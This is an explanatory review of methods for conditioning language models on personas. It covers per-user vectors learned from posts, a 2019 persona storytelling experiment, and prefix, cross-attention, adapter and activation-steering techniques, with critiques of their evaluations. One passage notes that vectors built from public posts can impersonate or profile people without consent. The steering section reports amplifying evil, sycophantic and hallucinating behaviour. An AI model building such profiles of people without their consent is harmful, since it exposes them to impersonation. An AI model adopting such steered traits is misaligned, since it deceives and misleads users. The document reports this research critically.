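With a generic prefix, the two NLLs are equal and the penalty is always 0.15. If a person's own vector gives an NLL of 3.0 and the other person's gives 3.1, the penalty is 0.05, and it falls to zero once the gap reaches 0.15. This pushes the adapter to use the vector, but not necessarily for personality. If one person posts about horses and another about tax law, vectors that encode those topics would also satisfy the margin.

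The norm loss is the sum of the squared numbers in z. It keeps the free vectors from drifting into regions where the adapter wasn't trained, which would spoil the generated text.

The encoder is trained to predict a person's vector from their posts, so that it can supply vectors for people who have no free vector. Its loss is the squared distance between a training person's free vector and the encoder's prediction. This loss updates only the encoder, so the free vectors do not move toward values that are easy to predict.

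### From posts to a new person's vector

For a new person, LUAR, an existing encoder trained to recognize who wrote a text, first turns each post into 512 numbers. Cho and Cheong's encoder then uses attention to combine the numbers from up to 32 posts, regardless of their order, and predicts the person's 128 numbers in one pass.

An optional second step refines the prediction. With the adapter and the language model fixed, the system adjusts the vector's 128 numbers for 60 steps to make the person's posts more probable, using four posts per step and the same norm penalty. This takes about 30 seconds, and the stored vector is reused for all later requests. The refined vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.635 to the encoder's predictions (1 would mean the same direction), so the predictions were often fairly inaccurate.

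Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, avoid optimizing a vector for each new user. During training, their encoder computes a vector from some of a person's texts, and the loss depends on how well that vector predicts other texts by the same person. This makes the encoder less likely to store details of a single post. Cho and Cheong's refinement lacks this safeguard because it fits the vector to the posts it was given.

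### The test on 360 people

Cho and Cheong tested the method on 120 people from each collection, none of whom were in the training data. The conditioned model answered eight neutral prompts about everyday situations, such as a plan cancelled at the last minute, and twelve interview questions meant to bring out particular traits. One interview question was how the person would spend the first ten minutes of a party where they knew only one guest.

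Persona classifiers, trained only on real people's posts, then estimated each person's traits from the model's answers. For MBTI and Essays, the result is the area under the curve (AUC). For introversion and extraversion, for example, this is the probability that a randomly chosen extravert gets a higher extraversion score than a randomly chosen introvert. Perfect ranking gives 1. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does calling everyone an introvert, however many introverts there are. For PANDORA, the result is the correlation between estimated and recorded Big Five scores. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for neutral prompts and the second is for interviews.

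| What the model received | MBTI (AUC) | Essays (AUC) | PANDORA (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined vector | 0.754 / 0.782 | 0.563 / 0.588 | 0.135 / 0.164 |
| Encoder's vector | 0.649 / 0.729 | 0.579 / 0.573 | 0.204 / 0.143 |
| PPlug | 0.661 / 0.632 | 0.561 / 0.589 | 0.203 / 0.208 |
| DEP | 0.634 / 0.643 | 0.564 / 0.595 | 0.179 / 0.156 |
| Traits named in the prompt | 0.651 / 0.655 | 0.601 / 0.526 | 0.054 / 0.079 |
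| Five of the person's posts | 0.592 / 0.656 | 0.560 / 0.567 | 0.084 / 0.104 |
| Another person's vector | 0.499 / 0.468 | 0.473 / 0.513 | 0.032 / 0.034 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.528 / 0.556 | 0.534 / 0.487 | 0.040 / −0.006 |

On MBTI, the refined vectors clearly beat everything else. The wrong-person control was close to 0.5, so the model was responding to information about the right person and not just to the presence of a prefix.

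Cho and Cheong made the comparison with PPlug and DEP fairer by rebuilding both methods with their own post encoder, prefix length and training budget. But only Cho and Cheong's method was refined with 60 steps of optimization on each test person's posts, so the encoder's unrefined vector is the closer match to PPlug and DEP. That vector beat both methods on interviews but did no better than PPlug on neutral prompts. Most of the full method's advantage came from the refinement.

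Using LUAR might also have favored the method. LUAR captures writing style, and Cho and Cheong used it both to build the vectors and to score the answers, so a model that merely copied someone's style could score well. When they repeated the scoring with two general text encoders, the refined vectors still came first, at 0.686 for both sets of questions with RoBERTa-large and about 0.79 with MiniLM. The margins were smallest with RoBERTa-large, where the lead over PPlug was statistically significant for both sets, but the lead over DEP was significant only for neutral prompts.

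The Big Five results are weak for every method. No AUC on Essays exceeded 0.601, no correlation on PANDORA exceeded 0.208, and no method led consistently. The scoring may be part of the problem, since Big Five traits are hard to infer even from human writing. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, tested five language models on collections that included Essays and PANDORA, and found none that judged the traits reliably without training examples. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025), the correlations between predicted and true scores stayed below 0.30. Cho and Cheong do not report how the same classifiers score the 360 people's real posts, which would have shown how much room there was for improvement.

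The MBTI scores may also be inflated because the Kaggle posts come from a forum where people discuss their types. *Can Large Language Models Understand You Better?* (2024) lists "label leakage" as a fault of such collections, meaning that posts contain a type like "ENFP" or a word like "introverted". *Psycholinguistic Tripartite Graph Network for Personality Detection* (2021) deletes these words before training a classifier, but Cho and Cheong describe no such step. A vector fitted to posts about being an introvert could make the model mention introversion, and a classifier trained on similar posts would then label the text introverted, which would raise the score.

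### Moving a vector to another model

A soft prefix normally works only with the model it was trained for. *Don't Start Over* (2026) points out that if a company stores a prefix for each user, replacing the model makes them all obsolete. Cho and Cheong's design could avoid this problem because the 128 numbers are separate from the adapter that translates them.

To test this, they kept the vectors and the encoder from the Qwen experiment and trained only a new adapter, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The MBTI AUC was 0.592 with the right person's vector, 0.492 with another person's and 0.451 with none. The difference between the first two was 0.100 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.198), so some information transferred, but the amount is very uncertain. Results also varied by trait. The AUC reached 0.642 for thinking versus feeling and 0.632 for sensing versus intuition, but for extraversion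 it was lower with the right person's vector (0.529) than with another person's (0.580).

### What a vector can carry, and the risk of impersonation

Two extraverts can have different vectors, because a vector can encode dialect, favorite subjects, sentence length and anything else that helps predict a person's words. A vector can also represent degrees of a trait, unlike a named category.

Cho and Cheong's test barely measures this advantage, because its classifiers detect only MBTI and Big Five traits. Swapping the vectors of two introverts could leave their introversion scores unchanged. Luan and colleagues' experiment came closer to testing whether a vector captures an individual, because its judges matched replies to a particular user's tweets.

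Much of the information in the vectors seems to be about something other than personality type. Simple classifiers could predict the four MBTI preferences from the vectors with AUCs between 0.644 and 0.741. But Cho and Cheong report that none of the ten directions in which the vectors varied most correlated significantly with any preference. This finding is open to doubt, because the strongest correlation was 0.393, which would normally be significant in a group of 120. They also conclude that the four preferences are represented largely independently, because the corresponding directions are almost perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of 0.105. That is weak evidence, since two random directions in 128 dimensions would average about 0.07.

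Cho and Cheong warn that their method keeps part of a person's style and could be used to impersonate or profile people without their consent. The method needs only some of a person's posts, and public posts are enough. Cho and Cheong have not released the vectors of real people, and they want any deployment to require the consent of the person represented.

Liu and colleagues see a privacy benefit in persona vectors, because users could compute their own and upload the vectors instead of their texts. The texts would stay private, but a vector would still reveal something about its owner. Cho and Cheong's classifiers recovered MBTI preferences from vectors trained without personality labels.

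## The 2019 storytelling experiment on codes and vectors

At a workshop in Florence in August 2019, Prabhumoye and colleagues presented an experiment in which they added a one-hot code and several kinds of persona vector to the same story generator. The best labelled generator beat the unlabelled one by less than half a percentage point in average accuracy. The experiment's design makes it impossible to tell which of the two kinds of label works better.

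### From five photographs to five sentences

The task, visual storytelling, is to write one sentence for each of five photographs so that the sentences form a story. A story can add feelings and motives that a plain description would leave out. *VIST-GPT* (2025), a paper on visual storytelling with large language models, gives the example of inferring that someone sitting on a bench is bored.

The training set contained 40,155 photo sequences with stories by people who had not been asked to imitate a persona. No collection of such stories with persona labels existed, so Prabhumoye and colleagues divided the stories at random into five parts of 8,031 each and gave each part a different target persona. A cheerful story about a wedding could therefore be labeled "skeptical". The team took examples of how the personas sound from Image-Chat, whose writers played assigned traits.

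### Five personas out of 215

To group Image-Chat's overlapping traits, the team passed every training utterance through the text encoder BERT, which gave a vector of 768 numbers. The vector for a trait is the average over its n utterances:

P = (1/n) Σₖ BERT(utteranceₖ)

Unlike the speaker vectors of Li and colleagues, these vectors are fixed before the generator's training begins.

The researchers then sorted the traits into 40 clusters using k-means, a standard method for grouping nearby vectors. They had also tried 5 and 20 clusters but preferred 40 after looking at the results. One cluster contained "calm", "gentle", "peaceful", "relaxed" and "mellow". They trained a classifier to assign utterances to the 40 clusters and kept the five that it recognized most accurately. This favored personas that a classifier can detect easily, perhaps because they use distinctive words. Results for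 these five may not hold for the other 35.

The team trained a yes-or-no classifier for each chosen cluster, using a convolutional network that detects short patterns of words. Half of each classifier's examples came from its target persona and half from the other four, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Persona | Traits in the cluster | Training utterances | Classifier accuracy |
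|---|---|---|---|
| Arrogant | Arrogant, conceited, egocentric, lazy, money-minded, narcissistic, pompous, resentful | 26,538 | 79.1% |
| Skeptical | Skeptical, paranoid | 6,614 | 81.1% |
| Energetic | Energetic, enthusiastic, exciting, happy, vivacious, excitable | 19,784 | 83.2% |
| Bland | Bland, uncreative | 6,646 | 78.0% |
| Patriotic | Patriotic | 3,262 | 84.1% |

The accuracies are for Image-Chat utterances that the classifiers had not seen in training, so they don't show how well the classifiers work on stories. Stories are a different kind of text and contain many neutral sentences, whereas almost every training utterance came from someone playing a part. The only neutral-sounding training examples were probably the bland ones.

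### Six generators

The unlabelled baseline is called Glocal, a blend of "global" and "local". An image-recognition network first turns each photograph into a list of features. An LSTM reads the features of all five photographs in both directions and produces a summary of the whole sequence, which is the global part. The features of the current photograph are the local part. Together they form a context vector zₖ of 2,048 numbers for sentence k. The decoder, another LSTM, receives zₖ at every word:

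p(sentence k) = Πₜ p(wordₜ | earlier words, zₖ)

The other five generators add a persona label to this formula. P is the persona vector, S is the average BERT vector of the human stories, e is a word vector, and square brackets join lists of numbers end to end.

| Generator | Label | Each word's probability depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Glocal | None | Earlier words, zₖ |
| MPP | Code | Earlier words, zₖ, code |
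| LEPC | Code and vector | Earlier words, [zₖ; P], code |
| LEPD | Code and vector | Earlier words as [e; P], zₖ, code |
| SEPC | Code and vector | Earlier words, zₖ − S + P, code |
| SEPD | Code and vector | Earlier words as e − S + P, zₖ, code |

The names of the four vector generators end in C if the vector is inserted into the context, and in D if it is inserted into the decoder's word vectors. They begin with L if the generator simply joins the vector to its input, and with S, for "stripped", if it subtracts the average story first.

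MPP stands for "multitask personality prediction". Besides imitating the human stories, it learns to write sentences in which the five classifiers recognize the requested persona. Its loss is

L = 0.5 L_story + 0.1 (L₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄ + L₅)

L_story measures how improbable the human sentence is under the generator, and each of the other terms is the error of one classifier. Training requires calculating how a small change in the generator would change the classifiers' output. This is difficult with actual words, because a small change either swaps one word for another or has no effect. The classifiers therefore take continuous word representations as input.

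### Subtracting an average style

SEPC and SEPD take their arithmetic from *neural-storyteller*, an earlier program that generates passages in the style of romance novels about a photograph. The program finds captions that fit the photograph and represents them as a vector x. It then shifts the style:

F(x) = x − c + b

Here c is the average vector of ordinary image captions, and b is the average vector of passages from romance novels. A decoder turns the result into text. One published sample, apparently about a beach, contains the sentence "She was in love with him for the first time in months". Replacing b with the average vector of Taylor Swift's lyrics produces text that resembles song lyrics.

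The decoder in that program had learned to reconstruct passages of novels from their vectors, and had never received a caption's vector. Subtracting c and adding b moves the caption's vector into the region the decoder was trained on. This works because the same encoder produces x, c and b, so their numbers have the same meaning.

Neither condition holds in the 2019 generators. They are trained on the shifted vectors from the start, so there is no familiar region to return to. Also, zₖ comes from photographs, while S and P come from text. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge this and describe SEPC as an attempt to associate the two. They don't explain how they added S and P, which have 768 numbers each, to a context vector with 2,048. For SEPD they lengthened the word vectors from 256 numbers to 768, which also makes that generator larger.

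Simple algebra suggests that the subtraction should matter little. The decoder first multiplies its input by a matrix of trained weights W. Assuming that the vectors have the same length,

W(z − S + P) = Wz + WP − WS

The last term is the same for every story and persona, so the layer's bias can cancel it. This leaves a shift that depends on the persona. Joining P to the input also produces such a shift, with separate weights for P, so the first layer of LEPC can compute everything that the first layer of SEPC can. The two may still behave differently, because training starts from different values and may find different solutions. But the formula is no reason to think that SEPC strips the story style from the text.

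### The scores

The team had each generator write stories for the test photographs and ran the classifiers on every sentence. They also measured ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that the generated and human texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The persona columns show accuracy in percent, and the mean is the simple average of those five figures.

| Generator | Arrogant | Skeptical | Energetic | Bland | Patriotic | Mean | ROUGE-L |
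|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glocal | 69.90 | 73.29 | 51.55 | 34.91 | 65.86 | 59.10 | 0.1805 |
| MPP | 69.35 | 72.44 | 47.54 | 33.83 | 58.49 | 56.33 | 0.1713 |
| LEPC | 70.10 | 73.24 | 52.13 | 34.59 | 66.42 | 59.30 | 0.1814 |
| LEPD | 76.44 | 79.20 | 33.71 | 34.02 | 67.13 | 58.10 | 0.1731 |
| SEPC | 76.76 | 77.00 | 32.84 | 44.53 | 60.08 | 58.24 | 0.1665 |
| SEPD | 78.14 | 79.44 | 31.33 | 34.99 | 73.88 | 59.56 | 0.1689 |

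MPP, the only generator with a code and no vector, scored below the unlabelled baseline for all five personas. LEPC scored above the baseline for three of them, by at most 0.6 points, and its mean was 0.2 points higher. SEPD had the highest mean, 0.45 points above the baseline. Each generator has one result per persona, with no confidence interval, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

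For individual personas, LEPD, SEPC and SEPD differed from the baseline by much more than their means did. All three scored 4 to 8 points above the baseline for the arrogant and skeptical personas and 18 to 20 points below it for the energetic one. This could happen if the label changed all of a generator's text in the same way, whichever persona the user requested.

In their discussion, the researchers write that SEPC gave the best results for three personas, but the table in the *Proceedings of the Second Workshop on Storytelling* (2019) shows SEPD ahead for three (arrogant, skeptical and patriotic) and SEPC for only one (bland). The statement in the discussion is probably wrong. Elsewhere in the discussion, they observe that inserting the vector at the context worked better than at the word level for LEPC and LEPD but worse for SEPC and SEPD, which agrees with the table.

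On ROUGE-L, LEPC scored almost the same as the baseline, while the other labelled generators scored 0.007 to 0.014 lower. Prabhumoye and colleagues expected some loss because their generators also had to express a personality drawn from a different dataset.

### A birthday party in the energetic persona

The paper illustrates the generators with one set of photographs of a family birthday and the requested persona "energetic". Prabhumoye and colleagues point out that every sentence generated by MPP, LEPC and LEPD contains a word related to happiness. Two of SEPC's sentences do, and one of SEPD's. For the fourth photograph, the baseline generated "she is being silly", while LEPC generated "she was very excited to play with a kid".

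This is weak evidence that the label had an effect, because the photographs themselves are cheerful. The baseline also began with "the family is having a great time" and mentioned someone who was "happy to see his grandson". A skeptical or arrogant story about the same party would have been a better test, but the paper doesn't include one.

SEPD's story is barely coherent. It opens with "the family is a great time" and continues with "it was a lot of a big". The third sentence stops after "there were a lot", and the last is "they were a very". The researchers report that most of SEPD's stories have such problems. SEPC's sentences are mostly grammatical, but the first one, "the parade was very beautiful", is unrelated to a family birthday.

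Prabhumoye and colleagues suspect that the subtraction removed features of the word vectors that the decoder needs to form sentences. They suggest keeping the original word vector and joining the shifted one to it. But within a story, SEPD shifts every word vector by the same amount, P − S, so the differences between them don't change. If the entries of P and S are much larger than those of the word vectors, the decoder may have had trouble learning from these differences. The longer word vectors or the classifier loss could also be responsible. The experiment did not test these possibilities separately.

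SEPD's results also show that the automatic scores are a poor measure of text quality. SEPD has the highest mean accuracy of the six generators and a higher ROUGE-L than SEPC, even though its grammar is much worse. No human raters scored the stories for persona or naturalness.

### Labels that predict nothing

The most serious problem is the random assignment of personas to stories. Since nobody wrote the stories in those personas, the label contains no information about the text:

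p(story | photographs, label) = p(story | photographs)

A generator that learns only to imitate the stories does best by ignoring the label. If it does use the label, it has picked up coincidences in the training set, such as beach holidays being slightly more common in the fifth of the stories labeled patriotic than in the rest.

Image-Chat differs because its writers knew their trait before they started. When Shuster and colleagues gave their dialogue generator the trait as well as the photograph and the earlier conversation, its ROUGE-L rose from 22.6 to 24.3 on a scale of 100. *Engaging Image Captioning Via Personality* is an even closer comparison. Crowdworkers wrote captions to fit a given trait, and the generators joined a trait vector of 512 numbers to every word vector in the decoder, as LEPD does. But training adjusted the vector, and the trait helped to predict the caption. With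 the trait vector, the study's best generator scored 16.5 on CIDEr, another measure of overlap with human captions. The human text in the story experiment has no persona, so measuring overlap with it can't show how well a generator expresses one.

The story generators could have learned what "skeptical" means only from the classifier loss. Prabhumoye and colleagues give the formula for this loss for MPP and describe the vector generators as extensions of that model, so these probably used it too. If they did, the same five classifiers helped train the generators and then scored them, which tends to inflate scores. MPP still scored below a baseline trained without the classifiers, so the classifier loss seems not to have worked, at least in MPP.

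The persona vectors could not replace it. The generator never learned to turn BERT vectors into text, so it could not use the information that an average of them contains about how skeptical people talk in Image-Chat. During training it received only five different persona vectors, each paired with a random selection of stories, so they served as little more than identifiers.

### A code against a code with a vector

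Even with suitable stories, the experiment would not have compared a code with a vector, because all four vector generators also use the one-hot code. The code already gives each persona its own learned column, so adding P at the same point doesn't let the first layer make any new persona-dependent shift.

The vector might still make learning easier because of its length. Prabhumoye, Black and Salakhutdinov (2020), in *Exploring Controllable Text Generation Techniques*, warn that a generator may fail to use a label that is much shorter than the vector it is joined to. MPP joins a code of five numbers, four of them zeros, to a context vector of 2,048. LEPC adds another 768 numbers that depend on the persona. The extra length could explain why LEPC's mean accuracy was 3 points higher than MPP's, even if the content of the BERT vectors was useless. Replacing each persona vector with 768 random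 numbers would have tested this.

The experiment also did not test personas absent from training, the case in which computed vectors have their main practical advantage over codes. The calm and gentle cluster, for example, would have had a BERT vector but no position in the code.

### What the accuracy figures may count

The paper describes the score as classification accuracy for the desired persona, calculated sentence by sentence. The baseline's results are hard to reconcile with the obvious interpretation, target accuracy, which is the share of sentences requested in a persona that the persona's classifier accepts. The baseline, Glocal, receives no label, so its sentences should be much the same for every requested persona. If the score is target accuracy, the classifiers accepted about 70% of these sentences as arrogant and 73% as skeptical but only 52% as energetic, which is hard to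 believe because Glocal writes about families having a great time.

Another possibility is that each classifier judged all the test sentences and received credit both for accepting its own persona and for rejecting the other four. Suppose that each persona was the target for a fifth of the sentences, and that a classifier accepts a share q of them regardless of the target. Its accuracy is then

0.2q + 0.8(1 − q) = 0.8 − 0.6q

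By this formula, the classifiers accepted 17% of the baseline's sentences as arrogant, 11% as skeptical, 47% as energetic, 75% as bland and 24% as patriotic. These figures are much more plausible for simple, cheerful stories. The formula would also explain why no score in the table exceeds 79.44%, since a classifier that rejects every sentence gets 80%.

The paper doesn't settle which interpretation is right. Under the second, a high score can indicate failure. A generator that ignored the label would match SEPD's 79.44% for the skeptical persona if only about 1% of its sentences sounded skeptical. Generators that ignored the label could then have produced all 30 scores in the table.

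A larger table could have resolved this by showing, for each requested persona, the share of sentences that each of the five classifiers accepted. If the labels worked, the skeptical classifier would accept more sentences from the stories requested as skeptical than from the other stories.

### The researchers' caveats and a later design

Prabhumoye and colleagues noted that the classifiers' errors affect the accuracy figures, and that there was not enough evidence to choose between the context and the word vectors as insertion points. They planned to have people judge the persona and coherence of the stories, and to work toward a more stable evaluation method.

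Three of the four researchers summarized the experiment more confidently in their 2020 survey, writing that joining the vector preserves the story's meaning better, while subtraction gives a stronger signal of the personality. The ROUGE-L scores support the first claim, to the extent that word overlap measures meaning. The evidence for the second is mixed. SEPD's mean accuracy is 1.5 points higher than LEPD's, but SEPC's is 1.1 points lower than LEPC's.

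In *Attractive Storyteller*, Yang and Jin (2023) avoided the random labels by collecting fairy tales, romances and humorous stories from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books. They cut these into five-part stories and used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to find the best-matching photograph for each part. They then trained their generator on these approximate pairs and on ordinary photo stories. Because the labels matched the genres of the collected stories, they gave the generator information about the text.

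Separate classifiers, trained to tell each style from ordinary photo stories, identified the requested style in 98% of the generated fairy tales, 83% of the romances and 80% of the humorous stories. Fourteen graduate students rated fairy tales written for 50 sets of photographs on a scale from 0 to 3. Yang and Jin's generator scored 2.22 for style and 2.16 for coherence. A system that first wrote a factual story and then rewrote it in the fairy-tale style scored 1.08 for style, although the classifier had classified 54% of its stories as fairy tales.

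Parts of the decoder in Yang and Jin's generator have separate weights for each style, so choosing a style means choosing a set of weights. They did not compare codes with vectors.

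## Where a persona signal can enter a transformer

In the 2019 story generators, a persona signal could enter through the context or the decoder's word vectors. In a transformer, it can enter at any of dozens of layers. The signal has to affect the whole answer, which it can do from a position that later words attend to, by being added again at every new word, or through changes to the weights that process all words.

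### Soft prefixes

An attention step consists of several heads that work in parallel. In each head, every position computes a query q, a key k and a value v from its current state. The head compares the query at position t with the keys of all positions up to t, then mixes their values in proportion to the match:

aₜⱼ = exp(qₜ · kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(qₜ · kᵢ / √d)  and  outₜ = Σⱼ aₜⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the length of the query, and the weights aₜⱼ add up to 1.

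A soft prefix puts extra positions in front of the text, with their own keys and values in every layer. If these positions attract a share λ of the attention from position t, then

outₜ = (1 − λ) × (output without the prefix) + λ × (weighted average of the prefix's values)

With λ = 0.2, a fifth of the head's output comes from the persona prefix. The model stores the keys and values of earlier positions, so the prefix stays available to every later word. A long conversation adds positions that compete with the prefix for attention, which can lower λ. Training changes only the network that produces the prefix, such as Cho and Cheong's adapter.

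The prefix can't change how the head divides the rest of its attention among the words, so it can't make the head attend to "party" instead of "homework", for example. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev et al., 2026) points out that this limit applies only to a single head with fixed word states. Once the prefix has altered those states, attention in later layers can shift.

### Cross-attention to persona vectors

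Cross-attention gives selected layers an extra attention step that covers only the persona vectors. In the version that Romanova and colleagues tested, it changes a word's state h in the residual stream to

h′ = h + tanh(α) W C(h, Z)

Z is a set of eight vectors that a trained encoder computes from a person's history and the current request. C is an attention step in which the query comes from the word and the keys and values come from Z. W is a trained matrix, and tanh(α) is a gate, a single trained number between −1 and 1 that scales the whole addition.

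The attention weights on the eight vectors in Z sum to 1 separately from those on the conversation, so the persona takes no attention away from the conversation's words. The model computes a new query to Z for each new word, which keeps the persona signal from fading as the text grows. This method adds about 17 million parameters per chosen layer, and the language model's original parameters stay frozen.

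If W and α both start at zero, neither ever changes. The gradient for W contains the factor tanh(α), and the gradient for α contains the output of the new step, which is zero as long as W is zero. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, three runs that started this way reached accuracies of 28%, 61% and 56%, compared with an average of 73% when only W started at zero. The model also had a soft prefix, which kept learning, so someone who saw only the 61% run might not have noticed that the cross-attention was contributing nothing.

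### What one layer of cross-attention added

Romanova and colleagues measured the benefit of an additional insertion point when a model sorts news articles into 15 categories, given six earlier articles from the same user. This is one of the few direct measurements of that benefit, although the task is not persona writing. They used a frozen Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and averaged three training runs. All the models in the table have a soft prefix.

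| Insertion | Trainable parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix only | 130 million | 73.9% |
| Prefix only, deeper encoder | 229 million | 66.9% |
| Prefix and cross-attention in 1 layer | 148 million | 77.8% |
| Prefix and cross-attention in 3 layers | 182 million | 77.2% |
| Prefix and cross-attention in 5 layers | 215 million | 78.0% |
| Prefix and cross-attention in 9 layers | 283 million | 79.4% |

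Adding cross-attention to one layer raised accuracy by 3.9 percentage points and required 14% more trainable parameters. Adding it to eight more layers raised accuracy by another 1.5 points and required 90% more trainable parameters. The second gain is uncertain because repeating one prefix run with the same random seed changed its accuracy by one point.

Romanova and colleagues do not claim to make a matched comparison of the two routes. Most of the trainable parameters (109 million) belong to an encoder that all the models share. Not counting this encoder, the one-layer model has 1.9 times as many trainable parameters as the prefix. Giving the prefix a deeper encoder lowered its accuracy and raised its training loss, so the larger prefixes fit even the training examples less well. A different training procedure might have fixed this. In single runs, prefixes of 32 or 64 vectors did no better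 than prefixes of eight.

The improvement also may not come from better use of the person's history. Z also encodes the current article, and a model that the researchers trained with the history hidden throughout still reached 77.1%, more than the prefix achieved with the history. The experiment does not show which depth is best, because all the added cross-attention was in the second half of the 36-layer model.

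### Trait scores as keys and values

*PsychAdapter* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) supplies a Big Five profile as five numbers, without persona text or an encoder. Each number is in standard deviations from the average, so (0, 0, 3, 0, 0) specifies extreme extraversion and average levels of the other four traits. The journal version appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026.

The method puts one dummy position in front of the text. In each layer l, trained matrices turn the profile p into that position's key and value:

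k = p W_K,l  and  v = p W_V,l

A soft prefix enters at the model's input and passes through its layers, and the words' states change only when they attend to the prefix. PsychAdapter instead gives each layer its own version of the profile, which avoids the fading that can occur when a label has to pass through many layers.

The values of different traits add up, as the columns of a binary trait code do, but the effect is not linear because the profile also determines the key. Reversing the profile reverses its contribution to the match between query and key, so a head that attends strongly to the dummy position for an extravert will tend to attend to it less for an introvert. Other heads may then have to carry the introverted signal.

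These matrices are tiny. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters they contain 393,216 numbers, or 0.005% of the model. (The paper says that the last layer has no such matrices, but this count fits a key and a value matrix in all 32 layers, each with five trait inputs and a constant.)

Vu and colleagues also trained low-rank adaptation (LoRA) weights. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer computes Wx + BAx. The LoRA weights make up about 98% of the parameters trained for Llama 3. They are the same for every profile, so they can make the model write like a blogger but can't by themselves make it write differently for an extravert profile than for an introvert profile.

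The training texts were tweets and the openings of blog posts. A separate model estimated each message's Big Five scores from its topics, so an extravert's post about a broken computer could get a low extraversion score. PsychAdapter's output reflects this scoring. With extraversion set to +3, it produced "the night is young and the party is just beginning", and at −3 it produced "i finally got the computer fixed".

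Two psychologists received sets of five texts written at −3, 0 and +3 on one trait and matched the sets to the levels. They were right 87.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. These levels were easy to tell apart, since only about one person in 700 scores above +3 on a normally distributed trait. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, choosing among five levels, identified the correct one for 73% of the Big Five texts from the Gemma version, compared with 20% for guessing.

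### Weights generated by a second network

*Dynamic Generation of Personalities with Large Language Models* (2024) introduces a method called DPG, which changes the model's weights for each persona. It uses hypernetworks, which are networks that output the weights of another network. In every attention layer, two hypernetworks, H_A and H_B, generate the LoRA matrices from the layer's input x:

y = Wx + BAx,  with A = H_A(x) and B = H_B(x)

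Only the hypernetworks learn. W stays frozen, and there is no fixed A or B to train.

The hypernetworks receive the profile only through the prompt, which gives the character's name and five trait scores from −5 to 5 in ordinary text. This text influences x through the layers below, and the generated weights then affect how the attention layers process the words. Omitting the scores from the prompt therefore weakens the persona. The researchers tested a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters on 64 new profiles and had GPT-4 estimate the traits expressed in its answers. The average distance between the requested and estimated profiles was 3.83 with the scores in the prompt and 6.07 without them. Replacing the character's name with an ordinary one made little difference (3.92).

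Ordinary LoRA weights trained on the same dialogues gave a distance of 5.62, and GPT-4 with a detailed prompt gave 6.21. The paper compares GPT-4's distance with 7.07 for random guessing, but that figure applies only to a requested profile of five zeros. For these 64 profiles, random guessing would give about 10, and a character with average scores on every trait would be about 7.4 away. GPT-4's answers were thus slightly closer to the requested profile than such a character's would be, and DPG's were much closer. But GPT-4 assigned the trait scores for both DPG's training data and its answers.

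### Adding a direction to the residual stream

A steering direction requires no training. Researchers have the model answer the same questions under prompts that induce a trait and prompts that suppress it, record the residual stream at one layer, and subtract the averages:

d = average h (trait prompts) − average h (neutral prompts)

During generation, they add this direction to the stream at that layer:

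h′ = h + α d

The number α sets the strength of the addition, and a negative value suppresses the trait. Many papers call d a persona vector, although it comes from the model's internal activity, not from training a vector for a person. The addition repeats at every word of the answer, and later words also attend to keys and values computed from the altered states.

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, examined how the point where a persona signal enters the model affects text quality. They used five pairs of prompts and 20 questions to extract a direction for each of six traits, including evil, humorous and passionate. GPT-4.1-mini then rated the steered answers from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence.

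Both amplifying and suppressing a trait reduced coherence, but amplifying did so sooner and faster. Scores on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice knowledge test, changed by at most 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths where the generated text had become incoherent, so a developer who relied on such a test could miss the problem.

Izawa and colleagues attribute the damage to the stream carrying facts, places and times along with style. A difference between two averages includes some of this unrelated content, and a larger α amplifies it along with the trait.

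### Steering three attention heads

To find a cleaner signal, Izawa and colleagues broke the attention output into its heads. If oᵢ is the output of head i and Wᵢ is the matrix that converts it to the format of the stream, then

attention output = Σᵢ oᵢ Wᵢ

Researchers calculated a separate direction dᵢ for each attention head and measured how much dᵢWᵢ contributed to the direction of the whole attention output. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same three heads in layer 20 were among the top contributors for all six traits. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same was true of three heads in layer 14. Switching off high-contributing heads in Qwen, beginning with those in layer 20, sharply reduced the traits that a prompt had induced, while coherence and MMLU scores held steady. Switching off random heads did not have this effect.

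To steer the model, the researchers added α dᵢ to the output of these three heads only. They compared insertion points by the average trait score they could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or above. For humor in Qwen, the score was 17.8 when they steered the stream after the layer's small network, 29.6 after the attention step, and 60.7 when they steered the three heads. Across six traits, each amplified and suppressed, steering the heads worked best in 11 of 12 cases in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama.

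The explanation in terms of location needs a qualification. Changing the heads adds the vector

α (d₁W₁ + d₂W₂ + d₃W₃)

to the residual stream immediately after the attention step, where the numbers 1 to 3 stand for the chosen heads. Adding a suitable direction to the stream at that point would do exactly the same thing. The gain over steering the stream there must therefore come from a better direction, which leaves out the other heads and everything that earlier layers contributed. Leaving out the earlier layers was not enough for humor in Qwen. Steering with the whole attention output scored 28.9, about the same as steering the stream after the attention step. Selecting the heads made the difference.

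The three exceptions in Llama were the attempts to make it more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. For hallucination, steering the stream after attention scored 56.3, while steering the heads scored only 38.5. Izawa and colleagues suggest that harmful behavior involves more of the network than style does. In two larger models, they found such heads in several layers, so three heads in one layer may not always be enough.

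### Spreading the strength over several layers

Another option is to divide the same strength among several layers. Zhao (2026), in *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals*, adds

hₗ′ = hₗ + wₗ s v

at each layer l from the middle of the network onward, where v is a steering direction of length 1, s is the total strength, and the weights wₗ add up to 1. Steering a single layer puts all of s in one place. Zhao also trained the weights in a separate experiment, but the main comparison used untrained ones, so it tests spreading in general and not a learned choice of layers.

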